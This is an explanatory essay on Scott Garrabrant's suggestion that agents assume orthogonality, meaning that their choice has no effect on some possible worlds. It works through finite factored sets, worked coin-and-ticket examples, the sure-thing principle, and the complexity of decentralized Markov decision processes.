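# Assuming that one's choice has no effect on some possible worlds: orthogonality as a simplification in decision-making

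## What does it mean to assume that a choice has no effect on some possible worlds?

Suppose an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program, or anything else that chooses between options) sees a coin land heads and then has to make a choice. It will usually consider the outcomes of its options given that the coin landed heads, and ignore the worlds in which the coin landed tails, as though its choice could not affect them. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Scott Garrabrant (2021) suggested that the agent is making an assumption, which it needs in order to decide and which may be only approximately true. He called this assumption *orthogonality*, a term from a mathematical framework he had developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mainly for another purpose. The proposal is unrelated to the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that an agent's intelligence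 and final goals can vary independently.

Ignoring the tails worlds is so common that it hardly looks like an assumption. To explain what it commits the agent to, we need a few terms from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the world.

### The coin and the ticket

Suppose the coin is fair and determines which of two urns an assistant draws a ball from. If it lands heads, the assistant draws from an urn in which three-quarters of the balls are red, and if it lands tails, from one in which a quarter are. The agent sees how the coin lands but not the ball, and can then pay 1 unit of money for a ticket that pays 2 units if the ball is red. The agent's *options* are buying and refusing.

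A *possible world* is one complete way things could be, described as finely as the decision needs. Here, four questions are enough to describe a world: how the coin landed, what colour the ball is, whether the agent would buy after seeing heads, and whether it would buy after seeing tails. Each question has two answers, so there are sixteen worlds. Each question also divides the worlds into non-overlapping groups, one for each answer, and such a division is called a *partition*. The coin question, for instance, splits the sixteen worlds into eight heads worlds and eight tails worlds. In MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, a talk introducing his framework, Garrabrant describes a partition as a question you could ask about a world that someone has hidden from you.

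The question "would the agent buy after seeing heads?" has an answer in all sixteen worlds, including the eight in which the coin landed tails and the agent never faced that choice. Something in a tails world could therefore, in principle, depend on what the agent would have done on heads. If the choice on heads existed only in the heads worlds, it would make no sense to ask whether it affected the tails worlds.

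A *policy* specifies what the agent does after each thing it might observe. With two possible observations and two options, there are four policies, such as "buy on heads, refuse on tails". An agent that has seen heads and is choosing what to do is choosing the heads half of its policy.

A *probability* is a number that gives the weight of a group of worlds, and the probabilities of all the groups in a partition add up to 1. Before anyone sees the coin, the probability of a red ball is 0.5, the average over the two urns. To find the *conditional probability* of red given heads, we consider only the heads worlds and divide the probability of "heads and red" (0.375) by the probability of heads (0.5), which gives 0.75. *Updating* means ruling out the worlds that conflict with what the agent saw and deciding by the resulting conditional probabilities.

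*Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the orthodox view is that an agent should pick the option with the highest expected utility. If utility is money gained, then after heads, buying the ticket has an expected utility of 0.75 × 2 − 1 = 0.5 and refusing has an expected utility of 0, so the agent should buy. If the agent had kept using the old probability of 0.5 for red, both options would have had an expected utility of 0.

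The agent could also have worked all this out before the toss, by comparing whole policies:

| Policy | Added by the heads worlds | Added by the tails worlds | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on heads, buy on tails | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Buy on heads, refuse on tails | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Refuse on heads, buy on tails | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Refuse on both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers in the tails column depend only on what the agent does on tails. Switching from "refuse" to "buy" on heads raises the total by 0.25, whatever the agent does on tails. So an agent that has seen heads and ignores the tails worlds makes the same choice as one that considers all sixteen worlds.

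That agreement holds because, under this game's rules, nobody on the tails side of the toss looks at what the agent would have done on heads. If somebody did look and paid the agent accordingly, the tails column could change with the choice on heads, and the shortcut could give the wrong answer.

### Three claims inside "no effect"

"My choice has no effect on those worlds" can express at least three different claims. The causal claim is that choosing one option rather than another does not cause one of those worlds to be the actual one. The probabilistic claim is that the choice and the group of worlds are *independent*, so learning which option the agent took does not change the group's probability. The claim about value is that the group adds the same amount to expected utility whichever option the agent takes. The three are easy to confuse because, in the ticket game, all of them are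 true of the tails worlds and the choice on heads.

An example with a second coin distinguishes them. The agent has seen the first coin land heads, and the second coin lies hidden under a cup. The agent must decide whether to press a button, which is free to press. The question now concerns the worlds in which the hidden coin shows tails when somebody lifts the cup.

Suppose pressing the button places a free bet that pays 4 units if the hidden coin shows tails. Pressing it doesn't influence the coin or provide evidence about it, so the choice has no causal or probabilistic effect on whether the coin shows tails. But if the coin is fair, the tails worlds add 2 units to the expected utility of pressing and nothing to that of not pressing. Every ordinary bet works this way, so the claim about value can be false even when the causal and probabilistic claims are true.

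In another version of the example, the agent receives 4 units on tails whether or not it presses, and pressing turns the hidden coin over. Pressing therefore causally influences the coin. But if the coin was fair to begin with, it shows tails with probability 0.5 whether or not the agent presses, so the choice and the coin are independent, and the tails worlds add 2 units either way. This holds only if the coin is exactly fair. If it had a 0.6 chance of lying tails up, pressing would reduce that chance to 0.4, and the tails worlds would add 1.6 units if the agent presses and 2.4 if it does not.

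In the final case, the button is disconnected from everything and the payment on tails is still 4 units, but the organiser placed the hidden coin after reading the player's record. Half of all players are bold and half are cautious. The organiser leaves tails up one time in four for bold players and three times in four for cautious ones. Bold players press the button nine times in ten, and cautious players one time in ten. Pressing has no effect on the coin, yet the coin shows tails with probability 0.3 among players who press and 0.7 among those who don't. Boldness influences both how the organiser places the coin and whether the player presses, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other.

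The value of the tails worlds in this last arrangement depends on which probability of tails one uses. Someone who uses the probability of tails given the choice gets 1.2 units for pressing and 2.8 for holding back. Someone who uses the overall probability of 0.5, because the button is not connected to anything, gets 2 units for both. Decision theorists have long disagreed about which to use. Titelbaum's chapter *Decision Theory* credits Richard Jeffrey's classic theory with improving on Leonard Savage's because Jeffrey's applies when states of the world depend probabilistically on acts.

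Two things can be probabilistically independent across all worlds but dependent within some subset of them. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of two fair coins tossed separately. The coins are independent over all four outcomes, but among the worlds where they match, seeing one coin tells you how the other landed. So an agent that wants to set the tails worlds aside cannot rely on its choice being independent, overall, of the things it cares about. It needs the choice to make no difference to those things within the tails worlds.

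In his talk, Garrabrant uses "orthogonality" for a relation in the structure underneath the probabilities, which is not quite any of these three claims, and keeps "independence" for the relation between the probabilities themselves. Roughly, two questions are orthogonal when no basic fact helps to settle both. Orthogonal questions stay independent whatever probabilities one gives to the basic facts. In the lever example, the choice and the position of the hidden coin are not orthogonal even if the coin is fair, because the position depends partly on the choice. In an interview, AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), he describes a probability of exactly one half as a "special coincidence" of the sort that can produce independence without orthogonality. The coin and the choice are also not orthogonal in the example of the organiser who reads records, because boldness helps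 to settle both.

Taking the free bet doesn't affect how the coin lies, but it can affect how much money the agent ends up with. An agent that assumes orthogonality therefore has to be clear about what it assumes its choice is orthogonal to.

### Where the proposal comes from

Most of Garrabrant's 2021 paper is about how to infer from probabilities which facts come before others in time, not about making decisions. Judea Pearl's method for doing this starts from a given list of variables and draws arrows between them. Garrabrant wanted a method that does not need the list, and the paper consists largely of definitions and proofs for one. In them, orthogonality is a property of the world, or at least of a model of the world.

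The idea that an agent might *assume* orthogonality appears near the end, in a four-sentence passage headed "Orthogonality as Simplifying Assumptions for Decisions". The passage is in a part on applications and future work, which Garrabrant warns is much more speculative than the rest. He says that some of its research directions will very likely be dead ends and that some of its claims may not survive a closer look. He writes that one could think of orthogonality as "something that an agent assumes to make decisions", and gives the example of the agent looking at a coin that came up heads. He adds that the assumption might be only approximately true, and that working with approximations is part of being an embedded agent. He concludes that orthogonality seems a useful language for some of the simplifying assumptions that agents might make.

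"Embedded" is used here in the sense of *Embedded Agency* (2019), where Demski and Garrabrant observe that the leading theories of rational agency tend to treat an agent as outside its environment, larger than it, and connected to it only through fixed channels. They call such agents "dualistic". An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about and cannot hold a full model of that world. On this view, we would expect the agent to simplify, and it might do so by dropping the tails worlds.

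The same paper is much more exact a few pages before the coin passage, where it defines what it means for an agent to *observe* an event. In Garrabrant's unusual sense of the word, an agent observes heads if it can safely assume that the coin landed heads, whether or not it did. This requires that the agent's choice not affect whether the coin lands heads, and that in the worlds where it doesn't, the choice not affect anything the agent cares about. Both conditions hold in the ticket game, and Garrabrant names two thought experiments from the literature in which one or the other fails. The definition thus separates the choice's effect on how likely the tails worlds are from its effect on what happens in them, which the phrase "no effect on the tails worlds" blurs together. The coin passage doesn't refer back to this definition, but it is natural to read it as describing a looser version,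 in which the agent acts as if it observed heads when the two conditions may hold only roughly.

Garrabrant seems to have done little with the suggestion since, at least in his writing about the framework. In the 2021 talk, it is one line in a list of future work. In the AXRP interview, he says that he does not plan to work with probability much, and that he wants the structural part of independence so that he can avoid thinking in terms of probability. That fits an agent that assumes orthogonality instead of calculating whether it holds, but he does not mention the coin. When Garrabrant and colleagues reworked the theory in 2024, the applications to agents they discussed were self-referencing systems and describing systems by their goals.

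The proposal is so far a suggestion with one example. The passage contains no theorem about agents that make the assumption, no rule for when to make it, and no estimate of what an agent loses if it is false. The word "approximately" also has no definite meaning yet, because Garrabrant defines two questions as orthogonal only if they have no basic facts in common. A single shared fact is enough to make them non-orthogonal, even if it has no practical importance.

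## How can the assumption be stated exactly?

For Garrabrant, two questions are orthogonal when no basic fact helps to settle both. To make this exact, he specifies the basic facts with a *finite factored set*, which is a finite set of worlds together with some basic questions, called *factors*. Every combination of answers to the factors fits exactly one world.

### Choosing the basic questions

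The ticket game has sixteen worlds, so we start with a smaller game. If the coin lands heads, the agent can buy a ticket and gain 1 unit, or refuse it and gain nothing. If the coin lands tails, nobody offers a ticket, and the agent receives a consolation prize of half a unit.

We can describe each world by how the coin landed and whether the agent would buy the ticket after seeing heads. This gives four worlds: heads-buy, heads-refuse, tails-buy and tails-refuse. In tails-buy, the agent never gets an offer, but it would have bought the ticket if the coin had landed heads.

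A *factorization* is a set of partitions such that every way of choosing one answer from each partition fits exactly one world. Partitions with only one part don't count, since a question with one possible answer can't be used to tell worlds apart. The coin question and the choice question form a factorization of the four worlds. For example, "tails" and "would buy" fit only tails-buy. The coin question and the question "how much does the agent gain?" do not form a factorization, because no world fits "heads" and "half a unit", and two worlds fit "tails" and "half a unit".

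The number of worlds is therefore the product of the number of answers each factor has. Four worlds can have either one factor with four answers or two factors with two answers each. The three ways to divide four worlds into two pairs are by the coin, by the choice, and by whether the coin and the choice *match*, where heads goes with buying and tails with refusing. Any two of these three questions form a factorization, which gives three factorizations, and the single four-answer factor gives a fourth. A set of sixteen worlds has 181,880,899,201 factorizations, according to Garrabrant's table.

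The four factorizations describe the same worlds but differ in which facts are basic. If the factors are the coin and the choice, those two determine whether they match. Suppose instead that an organiser first decides whether the coin will match the agent's choice, then works out what the agent would do on heads, and places the coin accordingly. The natural factors for that game are the choice and the match, which together determine the coin's position. We take the coin and the choice as factors unless we say otherwise.

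### Histories

The *history* of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle it. The history of the coin question contains only the coin, and the history of the choice question contains only the choice. The history of the question of how much the agent gains contains both. If we know only that the coin landed heads, the gain could be 1 or 0, and if we know only that the agent would buy, it could be 1 or a half.

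Garrabrant proves that there is always one smallest set, because if two sets of factors each settle a question, the factors they have in common settle it too. In the talk that MIRI published, he compares histories to the past light cones of physics, the regions of spacetime from which something could have influenced a given event. He also uses histories to define order in time. One question comes before another if its history is part of the other's. In the small game, the coin and the choice both come before the gain, as one would expect.

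Two questions are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common. In the small game, the coin and the choice are orthogonal, but the choice and the gain are not, because the choice is in both histories. If an agent's choice had no bearing on its gain, the agent would have nothing to decide. An agent that sets the tails worlds aside therefore assumes only that, within those worlds, its choice is orthogonal to what it cares about. To state this assumption, we need a version of history that can apply to just some of the worlds.

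### Histories within some of the worlds

The history of a question within a subset of worlds can't be defined as the smallest set of factors that settles the question once we know that the actual world is in the subset, because there may be no single smallest set. In the worlds where the two coins from the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues match, either coin alone settles how the first coin landed. These two sets of factors have nothing in common, so neither can be the smallest. Picking one anyway would also miss that the coins now carry information about each other.

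Garrabrant therefore also requires the subset to contain every hybrid of any two of its worlds, where a hybrid takes the answers to the history's factors from one world and the answers to all the other factors from the other. In the matching coins example, a hybrid that takes the first coin from "both heads" and the second from "both tails" has coins that differ, so it lies outside the subset. So the first coin isn't enough on its own, and the history of each coin within the matching worlds contains both coins.

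Restricting attention enlarged a history here, but it can also shrink one. In both tails worlds of the small game the agent gains half a unit, so we need no factor to settle the gain, and the gain's history within the tails worlds is empty. The history of the choice within those worlds is still the choice. The hybrid requirement is satisfied because a hybrid of two tails worlds always has the coin on tails.

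| Question | History in all four worlds | History within the heads worlds | History within the tails worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the coin land? | coin | empty | empty |
| Would the agent buy after heads? | choice | choice | choice |
| How much does the agent gain? | coin, choice | choice | empty |
| Do the coin and the choice match? | coin, choice | choice | choice |

Two questions are *conditionally orthogonal* given a subset if their histories within that subset share no factor. The histories of the choice and the gain share a factor across all four worlds and within the heads worlds, but not within the tails worlds.

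### What it takes to observe heads

Garrabrant's Definition 46, which the previous section paraphrased, can now be stated exactly. It involves a partition A, whose parts are the options open to the agent, an event E, which is a set of worlds such as the heads worlds, and a partition W, which captures everything the agent cares about. The agent A *observes* E with respect to W if

1. A is orthogonal to the question of whether E holds, and
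2. A is orthogonal to W given the worlds in which E does not hold.

In the small game, A is the choice, E is heads and W is the gain. The history of A is the choice itself, and the history of whether E holds is the coin, so A is orthogonal to whether E holds. Within the tails worlds, the history of W is empty, so A is orthogonal to W there. The agent therefore observes heads.

The same agent does not observe tails. For the agent to observe tails, its choice would have to be orthogonal to the gain within the heads worlds, but there the gain depends only on its choice. This fits our setup of the game, in which the agent chooses what to do on heads.

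Either condition can fail if the rules change. Suppose the consolation prize goes only to agents that would have refused the ticket. Then the gain within the tails worlds depends on the choice, and the agent no longer observes heads. Garrabrant mentions that the assumption fails in this way in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which the payment on one side of a coin toss depends on what the agent would do on the other.

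In another version, the prize is the original one, but the organiser works out the agent's choice before placing the coin, so the factors are the choice and the match. The gain on tails is again half a unit whatever the agent would do. But the coin's history now includes the choice, so the choice is not orthogonal to whether the coin shows heads. Transparent Newcomb, in which a predictor fills a see-through box according to what it expects the agent to do, fails the same part of the definition.

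The other two factorizations give the same result as the organiser's. If the coin and the match are the factors, the choice depends on both, so its history includes the coin. If there is only one factor, any two questions with more than one possible answer both depend on it. Therefore only one of the four factorizations lets the agent observe heads, even though the worlds and payments are the same in all of them. To determine whether it may ignore the tails worlds, the agent has to know, or assume, which facts depend on which, as well as the possible outcomes and their payments.

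### Why the choice needs an answer on tails

A partition has to put every world in some group, so A must have an answer even in the worlds where the agent never acts. Suppose A is the question "what does the agent actually do?", with the answers "buys", "refuses" and "gets no offer". We need to know how the coin landed to answer this question, so its history includes the coin, and A is not orthogonal to whether the coin landed heads. The agent would then fail to observe heads even in the simplest game. This happens because buying a ticket, unlike being disposed to buy one, is possible only on heads, so anyone who learns that the agent bought learns how the coin landed.

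The two tails worlds differ only in what the agent would have done, but keeping both allows the coin and the choice to vary separately. Merging them would leave three worlds. Since three is prime, the only factorization would have a single factor, and no two questions with more than one answer would be orthogonal.

Definition 46 thus treats the agent as a rule for responding to heads, and the rule exists whichever way the coin lands. Anyone who thinks there is no fact about what an agent would have done in a situation it never faced cannot use the definition as it stands. Such a fact is fairly easy to make sense of for a computer program, since we can run the program on the input "heads" at any time. It is less clear what the fact would be for a person, and the framework assumes that such a fact exists.

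### An agent that responds to both sides

In the full ticket game, the agent could get an offer after either result, so its policy consists of a choice on heads and a choice on tails. To apply the definitions, we first need factors for the sixteen worlds.

The colour of the ball cannot be a factor alongside the coin, because we want the factors to be independent and red is more likely after heads. Instead, we can use a factor called the draw, which is whether the ball has the more common colour in its urn. In the heads urn three-quarters of the balls are red, and in the tails urn three-quarters are another colour, so the probability of drawing the more common colour is 0.75 for both urns. The coin, the draw, the choice on heads and the choice on tails then give sixteen worlds, and the coin and the draw determine the colour of the ball.

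This replacement works because the two urns mirror each other. If they didn't, we might need a separate draw for each urn, and so more worlds than we started with. Garrabrant allows for such extra worlds when he infers a factored set from data. Several worlds in the set can correspond to a single world that an observer can tell apart from the rest.

If we now take A to be the agent's whole policy, A doesn't observe heads, because the agent's gain within the tails worlds depends on the draw and on the choice on tails, and that choice is part of the policy. For the same reason, A doesn't observe tails. Yet the agent sees how the coin landed and can act on it.

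Definition 47 deals with this by letting the agent observe a whole partition X, such as the coin question, instead of a single event. It has two requirements. A must be orthogonal to X, and it must be possible to split A into parts, one for each answer to X, such that

- the parts taken together amount to A, and
- each part is orthogonal to W given the worlds in which its own answer to X is false.

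In the ticket game, the two parts are the choice on heads and the choice on tails. The history of the policy contains these two choices, and the history of the coin question contains only the coin, so A is orthogonal to X. Within the tails worlds, the history of the choice on heads contains only that choice, and the history of the gain contains the draw and the choice on tails, so the two histories share no factor. The same argument works within the heads worlds with the two choices swapped, so the agent observes the coin.

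Garrabrant describes the parts as "subagents", each of which observes a different answer. On this view, the agent that has seen heads and is deciding whether to buy is one subagent. It can ignore the tails worlds because the payments there depend on the other subagent, not on it.

By contrast, suppose an agent has to decide before the toss, so that its one decision applies whether the coin lands heads or tails. Its choice is a single factor with two answers, so it cannot be divided into smaller questions. However we split A, at least one part must be the entire choice. That part affects the gain on both heads and tails, so it is not orthogonal to the gain in the worlds it should not affect. The agent therefore does not observe the coin. Definition 47 distinguishes an agent that can respond to the coin from one that can't, without referring to eyes, signals or beliefs.

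### From orthogonality to probability

None of these definitions uses probabilities, but what Garrabrant calls the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets links them to probability. The theorem concerns probability distributions in which the factors are independent, meaning that the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its answers. For example, if the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the agent would buy with probability 0.7, heads-buy has probability 0.42.

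According to the theorem, X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, in *every*, such distribution and for all answers x, y and z to the three questions,

P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z).

If P(z) > 0, dividing both sides by P(z)² gives the usual definition of conditional independence, P(x and y given z) = P(x given z) × P(y given z).

The unsurprising direction of the theorem is that X and Y are independent if they depend on separate sets of factors and the factors are independent. The other direction is more useful for detecting false assumptions. If X and Y are not orthogonal, at least one distribution makes them dependent. To prove this, Garrabrant replaces the probabilities of the factors' answers with unknowns, which turns each side of the equation into a polynomial. He shows that X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when the two polynomials are identical. Different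 polynomials can agree for some values of the unknowns, but not for all.

Garrabrant and colleagues later restated the result under the name "structural independence". They present it as a generalisation of a classical theorem about the causal graphs that Pearl uses. The classical theorem covers only the variables in the graph, while theirs also covers anything one can compute from those variables, such as a sum. This matters for decisions because an agent often cares about a computed quantity, such as the gain in our small game.

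By the theorem, an agent that observes heads does not need to know the probabilities. However likely heads is, and however likely the agent was to buy, its choice is independent of whether the coin landed heads and, within the tails worlds, of everything the agent cares about.

### When independence is a coincidence

The theorem does not let us infer orthogonality from independence in a single distribution. The standard counterexample uses two bits, X and Y, and their *exclusive-or*, V, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If the factors are X and Y, the history of V contains both bits, so X and V are not orthogonal.

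Now suppose both bits are fair, so that each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. V is 1 in two of the four, and in one of the two where X is 1. Learning X therefore doesn't change the probability that V is 1, so V and X are independent.

To see how fragile this is, let X be 1 with probability p and Y be 1 with probability q. X and V are both 1 when X is 1 and Y is 0, which has probability p(1 − q). If X and V were independent, this would equal P(X = 1) × P(V = 1). The difference between the two works out as

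p(1 − p)(1 − 2q).

This is zero only if q is exactly one half or X is certain to take one particular value. It doesn't matter whether X is fair, as long as Y is.

The button that turned over a hidden coin was an example of this, where X is whether the agent presses, Y is whether the coin first lay tails up, and V is whether it ended up tails. The ticket game contains a similar coincidence, because the ball's colour depends on the coin and the draw in the same exclusive-or pattern. If the coin is fair, you can't learn anything from the ball's colour about whether it was the more common colour in its urn.

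When both bits are fair, any two of X, Y and V are independent, but any two also determine the third, so X is not independent of Y and V taken together. But a question that is orthogonal to each of two others is always orthogonal to the pair, so no factored set can represent all three independences as orthogonality. Garrabrant counts this as a major obstacle to one of his intended applications, working out which logical facts come before others.

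It also causes trouble for an agent that hopes to learn from experience whether it observes heads. Suppose the coin in the small game is fair and the agent would buy with probability 0.7. The coin and the choice are independent, which fits the factorization that has them as factors. But the coin matches the choice with probability 0.5 whether or not the agent would buy, so the choice and the match are also independent. The probabilities therefore fit the ordinary toss and the organiser who works out the agent's choice equally well. The agent observes heads only in the ordinary game, but it could not tell the two games apart even with a complete record of how the coin landed and what it would have done.

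A biased coin rules out the organiser's factorization. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, it matches the choice with probability 0.6 when the agent would buy and 0.4 when it would refuse, so the choice and the match are no longer independent. The factorization with a single factor remains possible because, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, it fits any probabilities. To conclude that the coin and the choice are orthogonal, the agent must also assume that their independence is not a coincidence.

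The theorem also covers only distributions in which the factors are independent, and an agent can choose its factors badly. In the example of the organiser who read the player's record, boldness influenced both the coin and the choice. If the agent's model has the coin and the choice as its only factors, they are orthogonal by construction, and no distribution the model allows can reproduce their correlation. Once the agent adds boldness as a factor, boldness appears in both histories, and the coin and the choice are no longer orthogonal. An agent that has overlooked boldness can verify that both conditions of Definition 46 hold in its model and still be wrong about the game it is playing.

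## Why does the assumption make a decision easier?

An agent that observes heads, in the sense of Garrabrant's Definition 46, can "safely assume" that the coin landed heads, although it is usually unsafe to assume something that may be false. If the agent maximises expected utility, a little algebra shows why the assumption is safe and what the argument requires of the agent's preferences.

### Dropping the worlds a choice does not affect

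Take any event E, such as heads, and any option a. We can split the option's expected utility into a part from the worlds where E holds and a part from the worlds where it doesn't:

EU(a) = P(E given a) × V(a, E) + P(not E given a) × V(a, not E).

Here V(a, E) is the expected utility of a in the worlds where E holds, and V(a, not E) is its expected utility in the other worlds.

If the choice is independent of whether E holds, P(E given a) is the same for every option, so we can write it as P(E). If, within the worlds where E is false, the choice is also independent of everything the agent cares about, V(a, not E) is the same for every option too. Call it c. Then

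EU(a) = P(E) × V(a, E) + (1 − P(E)) × c.

When we compare a with another option b, the terms containing c cancel:

EU(a) − EU(b) = P(E) × (V(a, E) − V(b, E)).

As long as E has some chance of being true, the best option given E is also the best option overall. If E is false, the agent loses nothing by assuming it, because its choice affects nothing it cares about. The same reasoning supports the usual advice to voters to think only about the case in which their vote decides the election.

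The agent can choose without knowing c or P(E). In the small game with the consolation prize, buying the ticket is better than refusing by exactly the probability of heads. If we raised the prize on tails from half a unit to a million units, the agent should still buy the ticket.

The algebra fails if the choice affects whether E holds, even when the worlds outside E are worth the same whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent gets a prize of 2 units on tails whether or not it buys, while on heads buying is worth 1 unit and refusing is worth 0. An organiser makes the coin land heads with probability 0.9 if the agent would buy, and tails with probability 0.9 if it would refuse. Before the toss, an agent that would buy expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 units, and one that would refuse expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. An agent that considers only the heads worlds buys, since buying is better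 there by 1 unit, and so expects 0.7 units less than if it refused. It overlooks how its choice changes the chance of getting the prize.

Probabilistic independence is enough for the derivation, even if it is a coincidence, so orthogonality is not required. In fact, it is enough that the average utility outside E is the same for every option. If P(E given a) and V(a, not E) vary slightly between options, the agent may choose wrongly, but only between options that are close in value.

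With orthogonality, the agent doesn't have to check independence again when its probabilities change, by the fundamental theorem. An agent that knows its choice is orthogonal to the coin can learn that the coin is biased and still ignore the tails worlds. If the independence held only because the coin was exactly fair, as with the button that turned the coin over, the agent could no longer ignore those worlds after learning of the bias. The agent can also change how much it values each outcome without checking again, as long as the partition W still distinguishes everything it cares about.

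### Choosing a whole policy

The saving is larger if the agent has to choose a whole policy, which specifies one action for each possible observation. If there are 10 possible observations and the agent can take any of 3 actions after each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies.

Now suppose that the policy doesn't affect which observation occurs, and that each action affects the agent's utility only in the worlds where the agent makes the corresponding observation. We can then write the expected utility of a policy as a sum with ten terms,

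P(x₁) × V₁(a₁) + P(x₂) × V₂(a₂) + … + P(x₁₀) × V₁₀(a₁₀),

where xᵢ is an observation, aᵢ is the action the policy specifies for it, and Vᵢ(aᵢ) is the expected utility of that action given the observation. Changing one action changes only one term. To find the best policy, the agent can pick the best action for each observation separately, which takes 10 × 3 = 30 action values. With 20 observations, there would be about 3.5 billion policies but only 60 action values.

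The agent can also avoid most of this work by waiting until it has made an observation. It then needs to compare only the 3 actions available, and never has to work out what it would have done after the other nine observations.

The ticket game was too small to show any of this, because two observations and two options give four policies and four action values.

Even partial independence reduces the number of options the agent must consider. Suppose the payments after two of the ten observations depend on both of the corresponding actions, and the other eight observations are still separate. The agent must then consider 9 pairs of actions for the two linked observations and 24 single actions for the rest, or 33 options in all. But if the payment after every observation can depend on all ten actions, the agent may have to compare all 59,049 policies.

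### When value does not add up across worlds

So far, we have assumed that the value of a policy is a sum over worlds. This is true by definition for an agent that maximises expected utility. But an agent can have preferences that can't be expressed as such a sum, and it may then be wrong to ignore the tails worlds even if the agent's choice has no effect on them.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage described a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the outcome of the next presidential election relevant. He concludes that he should buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. So he should buy, even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle*, and he thought that hardly any other principle of choice outside logic was so readily accepted. Jeffrey, and later Pearl, pointed out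 that this reasoning is valid only if buying doesn't affect who wins.

Savage's formal version compares options that have the same outcome in every world where E is false. Replacing that shared outcome with a different shared one should not change the agent's preference between the options. This property lets the agent ignore the prize on tails.

People don't always ignore outcomes that their choice can't affect. A well-known example by the economist Maurice Allais can be described as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. One option pays 1 million whichever ticket comes up. The other pays 5 million on tickets 1 to 10, nothing on ticket 11, and 1 million on tickets 12 to 100. Many people prefer the certain million. But if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people prefer the chance of 5 million. Their preference depends on what tickets 12 to 100 pay, even though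 their choice affects neither which ticket comes up nor what those tickets pay.

A violation can seem quite reasonable, even if we regard this one as a mistake. In an example by another economist, Mark Machina, a mother has one treat, which she can't divide, and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either one outright. Suppose she plans to give it to Abigail on heads and to Benjamin on tails, and the coin lands heads.

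The mother goes wrong if she now ignores the tails worlds. We can show this by giving each policy a score of 4q(1 − q), where q is the probability that Abigail gets the treat. The score is 1 if the children have equal chances and 0 if one of them is certain to get it. Within the heads worlds, giving the treat to Abigail scores 0 and tossing the coin again scores 1, so the mother should toss again. If the coin lands heads a second time, she should toss a third time for the same reason. But before the first toss, her original plan scored 1, while a plan to toss once more after heads would have given Abigail a 1/4 chance and scored 0.75.

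The mother's choice on heads doesn't affect how the coin landed or who gets the treat on tails. If W is the question of who gets the treat, she observes heads according to Definition 46. Ignoring the tails worlds still misleads her, since giving the treat to Abigail is fair only because Benjamin also had a chance of getting it.

If the mother cares about more than who gets the treat, we can count "Benjamin misses out after a fair toss" and "Benjamin misses out without a chance" as different outcomes, which makes her preferences a sum over worlds again. But W must then include whether each child had a fair chance. In the tails worlds, whether Abigail had one depends on what the mother would have done on heads, so the choice on heads is no longer orthogonal to W there.

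### Planning for several agents

Definition 47 divides an agent into subagents that share a goal and respond to different observations. Computer scientists have studied such teams, and their results show how greatly independence can simplify much larger problems.

The basic model is a *Markov decision process*. At each step, an agent sees the state of its environment and takes an action. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent receives a reward. The problem is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. In a *decentralized* Markov decision process, two or more agents act at once and share one reward. Each agent has its own observations, and only the combined observations of all the agents determine the state.

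Researchers classify such problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. To do this, they turn each problem into a yes-or-no question, such as whether any policy earns at least a given reward.

- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size.
- **NP** contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one might take much longer.
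- **PSPACE** contains those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.
- **NEXP** is like NP but allows exponential time for the check, so even writing down the proposed solution may take exponentially long.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

The problem of controlling a Markov decision process is P-complete for one agent that sees the whole state and PSPACE-complete for one agent that sees only part of it. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the decentralized problem is NEXP-complete with as few as two agents, at least when there are fewer steps than states. P and NEXP are known to differ, so no algorithm can solve every decentralized problem in polynomial time.

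The proof shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses a problem in which two agents each learn a random location on a huge board and must name a tile to put there. They avoid a penalty only if their answers fit together, for example by naming the same tile if they were given the same location. To be sure of avoiding it, they need a plan for tiling the whole board according to the rules. What one agent should answer for a location therefore depends on what the other would answer for the locations around it, including those nobody asks about, so the agents cannot choose their answers one observation at a time.

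*Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) studies teams whose members cannot affect one another's local states or observations. Its main example is a group of rovers exploring different areas of Mars without any contact. The rovers are linked only through the value of the data they collect. If two rovers do the same experiment at a site on the border of their areas, the second result adds little. But pictures of a site from two sides may be worth more together than separately, because scientists can use them to build a 3D model.

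If the rewards are separate too, the problem splits into one ordinary Markov decision process for each rover. The rewards are separate when the total is the sum of what each rover earns, or more generally when any improvement in one rover's reward improves the total. When the rovers' data can be redundant or complementary, they need a joint plan even though no rover can influence what happens to another.

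In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) proved that this intermediate problem, with independent states and observations but a joint reward, is NP-complete. They also explain why independence helps. In general, an agent may need to remember everything it has observed, because its past observations can contain clues about what the others are doing. For instance, if two robots are trying to meet, a robot in a spot with room for only one can infer that the other is elsewhere. If the agents' movements and observations are independent, an agent can't infer anything like this from its past observations, so it needs to know only its current local state and the time.

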